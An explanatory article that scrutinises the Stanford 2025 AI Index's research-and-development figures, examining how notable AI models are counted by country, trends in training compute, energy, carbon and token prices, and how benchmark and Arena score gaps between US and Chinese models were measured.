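# The 2025 AI Index on research and development, and the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI models

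## What the 2025 AI Index is and how it counts notable models by country

The AI Index is an annual report of data on artificial intelligence, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It covers topics from research output and technical performance to investment, policy and public opinion. It began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford program. The eighth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), came out in April 2025. HAI calls the AI Index an independent initiative. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee made up mostly of academics, with a few members who work at companies, including Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

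The 2025 AI Index's finding about the United States and China combines results from two chapters. According to Chapter 1, "Research and Development", institutions in the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, and institutions in China produced 15. Chapter 2, "Technical Performance", compares the test scores behind the claim that Chinese models had almost caught up. The fourth point in the report's summary presents both results together, so it is easy to cite Chapter 1 by mistake for the claim about quality.

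In the AI Index, a model is a collection of parameters, which are numbers whose values a program learns during training. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that runs on one. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Companies price the use of language models by the token. A model has open weights if people outside the developer can download its parameters. This was possible, under various conditions, for 24 of the 61 notable models of 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score models.

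Chapter 1 covers scientific publications, patents, notable models, computing hardware, the energy use and emissions of training, conference attendance and open-source software. HAI collects little of this data itself. The research group Epoch AI supplies the data on models, hardware and training costs, so the country count depends mostly on its work. The publication figures come from OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly literature, and the patent figures come from PATSTAT Global, a database of the European Patent Office. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, counted software projects, the firm Artificial Analysis provided prices for using models, and conference organizers reported attendance.

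### From a database to 40 and 15

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models that goes back to the 1950s, and it marks some of them as notable. The 2025 edition drew on about 900 entries. Stanford HAI describes the grounds for selection as advances in the state of the art, historical significance and high citation rates. The rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation in its 2026 form, are more specific. A model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

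- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as all this, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

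People apply these tests by hand, and the last one is explicitly a matter of judgment. The state-of-the-art test covers any task of genuine interest, so the database includes systems other than chatbots, such as AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, and ESM3 98B, a model of proteins. When a developer publishes one model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version trained with the most computation, so a whole family may get a single entry.

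The AI Index team copied the database as it stood on 17 March 2025, then credited each model to every country where at least one author of the paper introducing it had an institutional affiliation. An author's nationality doesn't matter, although the chapter's appendix uses the word. According to the appendix, an author at an international organization counts for the country of its headquarters unless the paper names a more specific location. Each country gets full credit regardless of how many authors worked there, so a model with one author in Beijing and twenty in California would count as one model for China and one for the United States.

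For 2024, the AI Index counts 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China, 3 from France, and 1 each from Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, which adds up to 62. The same chapter also breaks the year's models down by sector (55 from industry, 5 from industry and academia together, and 1 from industry and government together) and by type of access, and both of these breakdowns total 61. At least one model therefore appears under two countries. There may be more, since the country chart shows only selected countries and any omitted country would raise the sum. Double counting on this scale hardly affects the comparison between the United States and China, which depends much more on the date of the snapshot.

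### How the count moves

The 2025 edition lists 61 notable models for 2024, while the 2026 edition lists 98 for the same year. The count rose because Epoch AI found another 37 models, or came to regard them as notable, after the AI Index team copied its data in March 2025, only eleven weeks after the year ended. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but says that less prominent ones may take months.

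The 2026 edition exists in two versions with different counts, so a citation of "the 2026 AI Index" for these figures needs to specify the version. The chapter as first published, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and lists 50 notable models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. The revised full report uses a snapshot from 22 April 2026 and lists 59, 35 and 8. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter now gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

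| Snapshot | All models, 2023 | All models, 2024 | All models, 2025 | US and China, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 (2025 edition) | 105 | 61 | not covered | 40 and 15 (2024) |
| 12 February 2026 (2026 edition, original) | 119 | 98 | 95 | 50 and 30 (2025) |
| 22 April 2026 (2026 edition, revised) | 119 | 98 | 102 | 59 and 35 (2025) |

The totals come from the charts of models by access type, which may leave out a few models that Epoch AI had not yet classified.

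More than half of the decline in notable models that HAI reported for 2024 disappeared once late additions were counted. In the 2025 edition, HAI reported that all major regions had released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023. It suggested larger training runs, the growing complexity of the technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches as possible causes. The world total fell by 42% in that edition's snapshot, from 105 to 61, but by only 18% in the 2026 snapshots, from 119 to 98.

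The count for 2025 then changed similarly. In February 2026 it was 95 models, slightly below 2024, and HAI wrote that releases had declined across all major geographic areas. By April it was 102, slightly above 2024. The revised report still includes the sentence about the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers around it.

Neither version of the 2026 edition gives a corrected country count for 2024, because its chart labels only the final year. The original version does imply a minimum. If the American count fell to 50 in 2025 and the Chinese count fell to 30, then 2024 must have had at least 51 American and 31 Chinese models. The Chinese count would be more than double the 15 in the 2025 edition. The ratio of American to Chinese models, 2.7 to 1 in that edition, would be about 1.6 to 1 if both counts were at their minimum.

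All of this depends on one sentence about declines, though, and a rough check against the charts of models by organization gives a reason to be wary of it. Alibaba, which had the most notable models of any Chinese organization in 2024, has 14 for 2014 to 2024 in the 2025 edition. In the original 2026 chapter it has 25 for 2014 to 2025, of which 11 date from 2025, so its total through 2024 is still 14. The same subtraction takes the American chipmaker Nvidia from 17 to 27. If China's count for 2024 really did double, Alibaba contributed nothing, on balance, to the increase. A doubling without Alibaba is possible, since the developers that Epoch AI is likely to add late are the obscure ones. But the figures of 51 and 31 are an inference and should not go into a table as data.

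Anyone who needs the real number can count it from Epoch AI's notable-models file, which is free to download, and should note the download date. A copy from 2 May 2026 had 1,011 rows, according to spiceoogway's *Data Dictionary*, the documentation for a personal project.

Counts for earlier years also change between editions, and sometimes fall. The total for 2018 dropped from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition. A stricter citation rule would lower the count, and Epoch AI may have introduced one. Its documentation now gives a threshold of 5,000 citations, although elsewhere its site still gives 1,000.

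The figures usually cited for 2023, 61 American models and 15 Chinese, come from the 2024 edition. By the 2025 edition, the American count for 2023 had grown to 70, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A Fudan University commentary on the AI Index argues that the gap between the two countries has narrowed sharply, partly by comparing the 2024 edition's figures for 2023 with the 2025 edition's figures for 2024, which are 40 American models and 15 Chinese. Within the 2025 edition the American count falls even more steeply, from 70 to 40, but much of that fall must come from the unfinished count for 2024. It is safer to compare years only within one edition and to treat the latest year in any edition as incomplete.

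### What the count cannot show

Even a complete count would not show which country has the better models, because it gives the most capable language model of the year the same weight as a record holder on a narrow task. The count of 40 American models to 15 Chinese ones is compatible with a large American lead in quality, no lead or a Chinese lead.

Nor is it a count of developers. In the 2025 chart of organizations Alibaba has 6 notable models for 2024, and ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu AI have 2 each. Barring joint projects, five companies account for 14 of China's 15. All three of France's match the three of a single company, Mistral AI. (The text beside the chart has 4 for Alibaba and 6 for Google, where the bars have 6 and 7. It may come from an earlier draft.)

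Coverage is a harder problem because Epoch AI selects models by hand. HAI warns that the selection may miss models other people would call notable and may overlook countries whose models get less attention, and it asks readers to report omissions. In the 2026 edition, it warns more bluntly that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models". HAI argued in 2025 that the data can still reveal relative trends. That would be true if Epoch AI missed the same proportion of models in every country and every year. The proportion plainly varies by year, and there is some evidence that it varies by country too. When Epoch AI studied the computation behind Chinese models in January 2025, it dropped the notability requirement because, it said, models from China "have been less likely to be notable historically".

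That remark could mean that Epoch AI's staff have heard less about Chinese models, or that fewer Chinese models have met the criteria. The criteria favor models that set a record first. A model that matches the American record four months later does not advance the state of the art, so it enters the list only if it was costly enough, popular enough or cited enough, or if someone at Epoch AI argues for including it. A country whose developers follow quickly would have fewer notable models while staying close behind in performance, so the summary point can report a wide gap in the count and a narrow gap in test scores without contradiction.

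A count with a fixed threshold avoids some of this. Epoch AI also tracks large-scale models, those that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, whether or not anyone considers them notable. Developers in the United States made over half of the known ones and developers in China made a quarter, an American lead of a little over two to one. Epoch AI describes China's share as growing. This count can miss models because it depends on estimates of computation that many developers no longer help outsiders make.

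The chapter's figures on industry and academia need similar care, because the most recent year in any edition tends to exaggerate industry's dominance, real though it is. Industry alone produced 55 of the 61 notable models of 2024, or 90.2%, against 60% in 2023, and universities alone produced none. HAI cautions that Epoch AI had not identified any academic model as notable, which does not mean that there were none, and that academic papers often take years to gain recognition. (The footnote gives the year as 2023, presumably by mistake.) The criteria for notability make this delay almost inevitable, since a company's flagship model can qualify in its first weeks through its cost or number of users, while a university's model may have to wait for citations. The zero also leaves out five models that companies and universities made together; MIT and the University of California, Berkeley appear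 in the chart of organizations with two models each. For 2025, the original 2026 chapter gives industry 91.6% and academia alone one model, while the revised report gives industry 91.2% and academia alone two.

### Papers and patents

China leads on several other national measures in Chapter 1, and each measure has its own rule for assigning work to a country. In 2023 China accounted for 23.2% of AI publications and 22.6% of citations to them, against 9.2% and 13.0% for the United States. These are English-language publications within computer science. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, and about a fifth of the papers have no known country. (Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), the web summary of the chapter, has text about foundation models released in 2023 under its heading on publications, so it is better to quote the chapter itself.) The United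 States leads among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, with 64 in 2021, 59 in 2022 and 50 in 2023, while China had 33, 34 and 34. A joint paper again counts for every country involved, and HAI expects the lists to change as citations accumulate. China's share of the AI patents granted in 2023 was 69.7%, against 14.2% for the United States. HAI groups filings for the same invention into one family and assigns the family to the authority that published the earliest grant, wherever the inventors live. An American company whose invention first received a patent in China therefore adds to the Chinese total. Standards for granting patents also differ between countries, so HAI advises caution with the comparison.

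## Checking the figures on training compute, energy and the price of using models

Chapter 1's highlights also include doubling times for the computation, data and electrical power used to train AI models, carbon estimates for individual models, and a 280-fold fall in the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5. The growth rates mostly stand up to checking, but the price claim has a date error that makes the fall look twice as fast as it was.

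### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the number of these operations in a model's final training run. It leaves out the experiments that come before. The chapter gives the totals in petaFLOP, or units of 10^15 operations: 470 for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, 7,400 for the original Transformer of 2017, whose design underlies nearly all language models, and 38 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024. (A footnote defines a petaFLOP as 10^15 operations per second, which is a speed. The figures in the chapter are totals.)

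Many developers don't publish these totals, and Stanford HAI describes three ways in which Epoch AI estimates them. If a developer has disclosed its hardware, Epoch AI can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the top speed that the chips probably reached. If the developer has disclosed the model's design and training data, Epoch AI can count the operations instead. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. When neither method works, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. Estimates made this way can't be used to study how much extra compute improves performance, because they already rely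 on an assumed relationship between the two.

The chapter gives most growth rates as doubling times. They are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Quantity | Rate in the 2025 edition | Factor per year | Later figure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | doubles every 5 months | 5.3 | 4.4 (September 2025) |
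| Training data, language models | doubles every 8 months | 2.8 | none found |
| Power to train frontier models | doubles every year | 2.0 | none found |
| Chip performance per watt | rises 40% a year | 1.4 | about 1.26 (2026 edition) |
| Chip performance per dollar | cost falls 30% a year | 1.4 | 1.5 (November 2026) |

Rounding the doubling time to whole months has a large effect over several years. If training compute doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 4,096 in five years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (September 2025 version) puts growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, or a factor of about 1,650 over five years. Epoch AI rounds that rate to a doubling every six months, although 5.6 months is closer.

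The trend has held for the most compute-intensive language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that their training compute has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, and its older analysis put the factor at 4 to 5. But a slowdown in the last year would barely change a six-year average, and the leading American developers now disclose so little that the most recent estimates are the least reliable.

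Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Together these imply growth of 5.2 times a year, which matches the growth in compute. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI estimates costs from the same data on chips and running times that it uses to estimate compute.

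### Why power rises while chips improve

According to the chapter, chips become about 40% more energy efficient each year, yet the power needed to train a frontier model doubles. Both can be true because training compute grows faster than efficiency. The compute used in a training run equals the power it draws, times the operations its chips perform per unit of energy, times the length of the run. Twice the power and 1.4 times the efficiency therefore allow 2.8 times the compute in a run of the same length. The chapter says compute grows by a factor of 5.3 a year, so something else must account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

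Longer training runs account for part of the unexplained factor. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which reduces the factor to about 1.35. Developers may also have kept their chips busier or done more of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster. But the three rates describe different samples, which alone could explain the rest. The power trend covers frontier models, the compute trend covers all notable models, and the efficiency trend covers chips on the market. Using Epoch AI's later figure of 4.4 for annual compute growth, instead of 5.3, reduces the remainder to 1.1.

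The chapter measures power, the rate at which a training run uses energy, in watts. Runs have also become longer, so the energy per run has grown faster than the power, at roughly 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times a year. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 25.3 million watts for about 90 days, or about 55 million kilowatt-hours. In the 2026 edition's data, the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 3, needed more than 100 million watts.

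The 40% figure is uncertain. Stanford HAI illustrates it with two Nvidia chips, but the B100 of March 2024 performs 33.8 times as many operations per watt as the P100 of April 2016, which is an improvement of 56% a year. A trend fitted to many chips can easily differ from a comparison of two. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, leading chips are only about 10 times as efficient as those of a decade earlier, or 26% a year. That is hard to reconcile with 40%, because the two editions' charts show many of the same chips. At 26% a year, the factor left over after accounting for longer runs would be about 1.5.

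Epoch AI argues that developers have economic reasons not to let a training run exceed about nine months. On current trends, frontier models would reach that limit around 2027 (the 90% interval is 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

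### Compute growth in China and elsewhere

The most advanced American models have generally used far more training compute than Chinese ones. The chapter also reports that the ten largest Chinese language models by training compute have grown about threefold a year since late 2021, while those in the rest of the world have grown fivefold a year since 2018. At these rates, if the two groups had been level in late 2021, the models from outside China would have been using (5/3)^3, or about 4.6, times as much compute by late 2024. Any lead they already had in 2021 would multiply this further.

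The two rates cover different periods, and the second is for every country except China, not just the US. Epoch AI's own analysis also gives both rates since late 2021. For the ten largest models, they are 2.9 and 4.8, a difference that compounds to a factor of 4.5 over three years and so confirms the chapter's comparison. For the single largest model at each date, they are 3.1 and 4.2, which compounds to a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI considers its trends "not highly sensitive" to this choice. That is reasonable for the yearly rates, but the choice nearly halves the divergence after three years, so a range of 2.5 to 4.6 is safer to cite.

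In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI again finds that American models are more compute-intensive than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because American developers have not directly reported their training compute.

Slower growth in compute would matter less if Chinese developers were getting more out of each operation. The chapter's main example of this is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 after a training run that reportedly cost about $6 million. For American models, the AI Index estimates training costs of $79 million for GPT-4, $107 million for xAI's Grok-2 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Stanford HAI notes in a footnote that critics dispute the $6 million figure, arguing that the true cost of developing the model was far higher once salaries, capital spending and research are included.

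The critics are right that $6 million did not cover everything behind DeepSeek-V3, but the estimates for the American models leave out the same things. Epoch AI calculates those estimates by multiplying the hours that the chips ran by the hourly price a cloud provider would have charged. The $6 million can therefore be fairly, if roughly, compared with the $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, but not with a company's research budget or with the figure of more than $100 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for training GPT-4. Altman may have been counting more than the final run. The AI Index's figure for GPT-4 is at least a fifth below his, which also shows that the estimates are rough.

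### Carbon estimates

For carbon emissions, the AI Index team used developers' own figures where they existed and filled the gaps with an online calculator. The calculator takes the type of chip, the number of hours the chips ran, the cloud provider and the region, and returns tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The results for four of the models are:

- GPT-3 (2020): 588 tons
- GPT-4 (2023): 5,184 tons
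- Llama 3.1 405B (2024): 8,930 tons
- DeepSeek-V3 (2024): 597 tons

The average American is responsible for about 18 tons of carbon emissions a year, so training Llama 3.1 405B produced about as much as 500 Americans do in a year.

The team had to guess several inputs. It chose the provider from known partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, and the region from where the developer's team worked, although data centers can be far from a developer's offices. For newer chips such as Nvidia's H100, it substituted the older A100. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the A100 at 400, so if the team entered the hours that H100 chips actually ran, its estimate of their energy use would be about 43% too low. Stanford HAI reports that the calculator's results were largely consistent with emissions that developers had published. That gives the method some support, but it doesn't verify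 the guesses for companies that publish nothing.

The estimates cover only training, not hardware manufacturing, idle machines or later use of the model. HAI notes in the 2026 edition that answering users' queries can, within months, consume more energy than training did. The estimates may also leave out some of the emissions from training. Dividing the 8,930 tons for Llama 3.1 405B by its 55 million kilowatt-hours gives 0.16 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, less than half the average for the American electricity grid. This is probably because the power figure includes cooling and other equipment, while the carbon figure covers only the chips.

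The 2026 edition adds 59,200 tons for Grok 3 and 72,816 for Grok 4, also from xAI. Stanford HAI prints these without an error range, and the five digits for Grok 4 suggest a precision that nobody outside the company could have. A crude check is to scale up from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 14 times the compute of the Llama model, and 14 times the emissions would be about 125,000 tons. More efficient hardware or cleaner electricity could account for the lower published figure, and so could a wrong guess about the inputs. "Tens of thousands of tons, possibly more than 100,000" is as much as the evidence supports. (HAI also remarks that the figure exceeds the lifetime emissions of an average car, which are 63 tons. It exceeds them about 1,150 times over.)

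### The 280-fold fall in price

The chapter's best-known figure after the country count is the fall in the price of using a model. In November 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20.00 per million tokens. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored higher on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, cost $0.07. Stanford HAI calls this "a more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 18 months".

The 280-fold fall in price is correct, since 20.00 divided by 0.07 is 286, but it took just over 22 months, not 18. The table behind the claim, from Epoch AI, dates the two prices to 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024. A 286-fold fall in 18 months would be a factor of 43 a year, twice the 21.5 calculated from the exact dates.

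These are prices, although the chapter calls them costs. Each is a weighted average in which the price of input tokens (the text a user sends) counts three times as much as the price of output tokens (the text the model writes). A model that charges $1 for a million input tokens and $5 for a million output tokens goes into the data at $2. The weighting suits someone who submits long documents and wants short answers, so it understates the price for someone whose answers are longer than their questions.

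Epoch AI measures the trend at a fixed level of performance. It chooses a benchmark score and keeps each model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model that did. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price against the release date, and the slope gives the factor by which the price changes each year. This is a sensible way to separate price from quality, because otherwise an expensive new model would make prices appear to rise even if it were far better than the old one.

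The result depends heavily on the starting point. The first step accounts for nearly half of the fall on a logarithmic scale, although most of the models in the GPT-3.5 series came later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2.00 in March 2023, cutting the price tenfold from $20.00 in about three months. The remaining fall, from $2.00 to $0.07, took 19 months, a factor of 8 a year. Epoch AI's fitted line also depends on the starting point. At the level of GPT-3.5, which scored 64.8 on MMLU, its fitted prices fall by a factor of about 16 a year. At the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 68.0 and excludes only the $20.00 starting price from the data, the factor is about 9.

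HAI also repeats Epoch AI's range for different tasks, writing that prices "have fallen anywhere from 9 to 900 times per year", which means they are divided by between 9 and 900 each year, with a median of 50. The upper end is an extrapolation, since no one observed a 900-fold fall over a full year. Judging by the fitted prices in the table, it belongs to models at the level of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That series has four models, and the price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a factor of about 63 in seven months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest trends all began after January 2024 and may not persist.

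HAI's GPQA example also has the wrong date for its starting price. It gives the price as $15 in May 2024, but in Epoch AI's table that is the price of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. By May 2024, GPT-4o scored higher and cost $7.50. The fall from $15 to $0.12 therefore took 13 months rather than seven.

### From cheaper tokens to cheaper tasks

A task can be expensive even at a low price per token if the model needs many tokens to do it. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have made the difference between token price and task cost much larger, so Epoch AI excluded them from its price study. For the other models, it compared the cost of running a whole benchmark with token prices and found that the two had fallen at broadly similar rates. In the case with the largest discrepancy, cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and price by a factor of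 400.

A model with a higher price per token can also cost less to use overall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total bill was about a third as large.

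The fall in price at a fixed level of performance also doesn't mean that the best models are getting cheaper. In February 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times the $2.19 for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. These prices cover output only, so they aren't directly comparable with the $0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. They don't give the relative cost of a task either, since the two models may write answers of very different lengths.

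Prices fall much more slowly for someone who always buys a current model than for someone content with the performance of two years ago. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that token prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. Buyers in these tiers get much of the benefit of progress as better models instead of lower bills.

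Later estimates at fixed performance are also well below the median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and finds that much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run. Epoch AI gave "very roughly" the same range in February 2026. It also wrote that its earlier study was not ideal evidence, because the study left out reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to developers tuning models to the benchmarks or training on the test questions. Small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so even the newer figure could be too high.

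Prices at fixed performance have continued to fall quickly. The difference between 50 and the newer range of 5 to 10 times a year doesn't show that the decline slowed, since the methods differ. The GPT-3.5 series without its first price cut, at 8 times a year, already fell within that range. More recent evidence on capacity is also consistent with falling prices. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 18 November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much work. For a budget, 5 to 10 times a year is a better figure than 280-fold in 18 months, but it applies only if the buyer keeps the task and the required quality fixed.

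## How the report measured the gap between US and Chinese models

Two kinds of measurement support the claim that Chinese models had almost caught up. Four benchmarks score models on fixed sets of questions, and a public website, Chatbot Arena, ranks them by visitors' votes. For each measure, Stanford HAI reported the performance gap, which is the difference between the best American model and the best Chinese model at a given date.

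The American lead on the four benchmarks, in percentage points, was:

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, sciences and social sciences | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions in many disciplines that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs that must pass a set of tests | 31.6 | 3.7 |

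In the report's opening summary, HAI names MMLU and HumanEval as examples of near parity but leaves out MMMU, where the American lead was still 8.1 points. OpenAI's o1 had the best MMMU score of 2024, 78.2%, which puts the best Chinese model at about 70%. That was more than ten points above the 59.4% that Google's Gemini had scored at the end of 2023.

### How far to trust the benchmark gaps

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In the same chapter, HAI lists MMLU and HumanEval, its two examples of near parity, among the saturated benchmarks. The top score on MMLU was 92.3%, above the human baseline of 89.8%, and two models that both get nearly everything right can't have very different scores. Counting errors instead of correct answers makes the remaining difference easier to see. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. If o1 was the American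 model in the comparison, the Chinese model scored 93.2% and made nearly a third more mistakes (6.8% against 5.2%). The top score on MMMU was further from 100% than those on MMLU and MATH, and the gap between the US and Chinese models was larger.

Saturation doesn't fully explain the narrowing gap. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with more answer choices and fewer trivial questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, has the highest score in the chapter's MMLU-Pro chart, 84.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 80.3%. The chart omits the full o1, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 was the best model in the world, but it does show that a Chinese model was competitive on a test where scores could still rise. HAI did not compare the two countries on the hardest tests of the time, such as FrontierMath, where the best systems solved only 2% of the problems.

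Another possible source of error is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions, so that a high score partly reflects memory. HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Except for MMMU, which came out in late 2023, the benchmarks in the table date from 2020 and 2021, so their questions had years to spread across the web before the 2024 models appeared. Contamination could have raised the scores of both US and Chinese models, but it would have narrowed the measured gap only if it raised Chinese scores more. HAI presents no evidence on whether it did.

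HAI also took many scores from developers' own papers and announcements, assuming they were "accurate and factual", but developers don't all test in the same way. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step, which other developers had not done. According to HAI, developers' MMLU scores sometimes differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers measure later. The final gap on MMLU was 0.3 points, so nobody can tell from these figures which country was ahead on it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gap of 3.7 points amounts to six problems.

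The chart of the four gaps doesn't name the models, so the comparison is hard to check in detail. If the American model on MMLU was o1-preview, which holds the record of 92.3%, some Chinese model must have scored 92.0%.

The change over the year is much more certain than the final gaps. The American lead fell by 17.2 points on MMLU, 22.7 on MATH, 27.9 on HumanEval and 5.4 on MMMU. For errors to account for the whole fall on MMLU, the four scores behind it, one for each country at each date, would have to be wrong by an average of more than four points in the direction that exaggerates the narrowing. Chinese models therefore improved much faster than American ones on these tests during 2024. Because of saturation, they may not have closed the gap as much on harder work.

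### The invalid-question rates in the 2026 edition

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer key or more than one defensible answer. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that a review of nine benchmarks found "invalid question rates" from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. However, the vertical axis of HAI's chart is labeled "Precision@50", which is different from the share of a benchmark's questions that are invalid. The chart therefore doesn't show that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, a rate that would make small gaps between models' scores unreliable.

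The review is from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), who looked for questions with suspicious answer patterns, such as those that generally strong models get wrong and weak models get right. For each benchmark, they ranked the questions by suspicion and had the top 50 reviewed, mostly by experts. Precision@50 is the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid. It measures how well the method finds bad questions, but is a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole because the 50 are the ones most likely to be bad. Truong gave the same explanation in an article for Stanford HAI, where he said that more than eight in ten flagged questions had demonstrable flaws.

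The numbers in HAI's chart also seem to be in the wrong unit. One question in 50 is 2%, so every value of Precision@50 must be an even percentage, yet the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues report a maximum of 84%, exactly twice HAI's 42%. HAI probably plotted the number of invalid questions out of 50 and added percent signs. On GSM8K, that would mean 42 of the 50 flagged questions were invalid.

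GSM8K's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 5% for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, although the annotations they use mark 88 of 997 questions, or 9%. When they also counted failures of the automatic grader, about 30% of the first 100 questions were invalid. Most of these were grading failures, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". None of these figures is 42%, and none should be applied to other benchmarks.

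Such errors can still change a comparison between countries. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before researchers corrected the questions and the second-highest afterward.

### How votes become an Arena score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares models on visitors' own requests rather than a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then chooses the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, reports that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese. The scores therefore mostly show how well Chinese models served people writing in English.

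The site's operators compute the scores from visitors' votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. The method assumes that the chance of one AI model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The operators choose the scores that best fit the recorded votes, giving extra weight to pairs of models that the site showed less often. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked against each other even if visitors never compared them directly. HAI sometimes calls the results Elo scores, after the chess rating system that the site used at first.

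If *d* is the difference between two Arena scores, the higher-scoring model's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two models with the same rating each have an expected win rate of 50%. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point difference gives the higher-rated model 10 to 1 odds of winning. This is a win rate of 91%.

According to the 2025 AI Index, the best American model scored 1,385 in February 2025 and the best Chinese model scored 1,362. With that 23-point difference, visitors would have preferred the American model in about 53% of votes (1/(1 + 10^(−23/400)) ≈ 0.533) and the Chinese model in 47%.

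HAI instead expressed the gap as a percentage, 1.70%, or roughly 23 divided by 1,362. This percentage has no useful meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Chiang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model is "invariant to addition", meaning that adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would turn 1,385 and 1,362 into 385 and 362, and the gap would become 6.4%. Adding 1,000 would make it 1.0%. In both cases, the American model would still win 53% of votes. The percentage also shrinks as scores rise, so a constant gap would appear to narrow. A 23-point gap is 2.0% of a score of 1,150 but 1.7% of 1,362.

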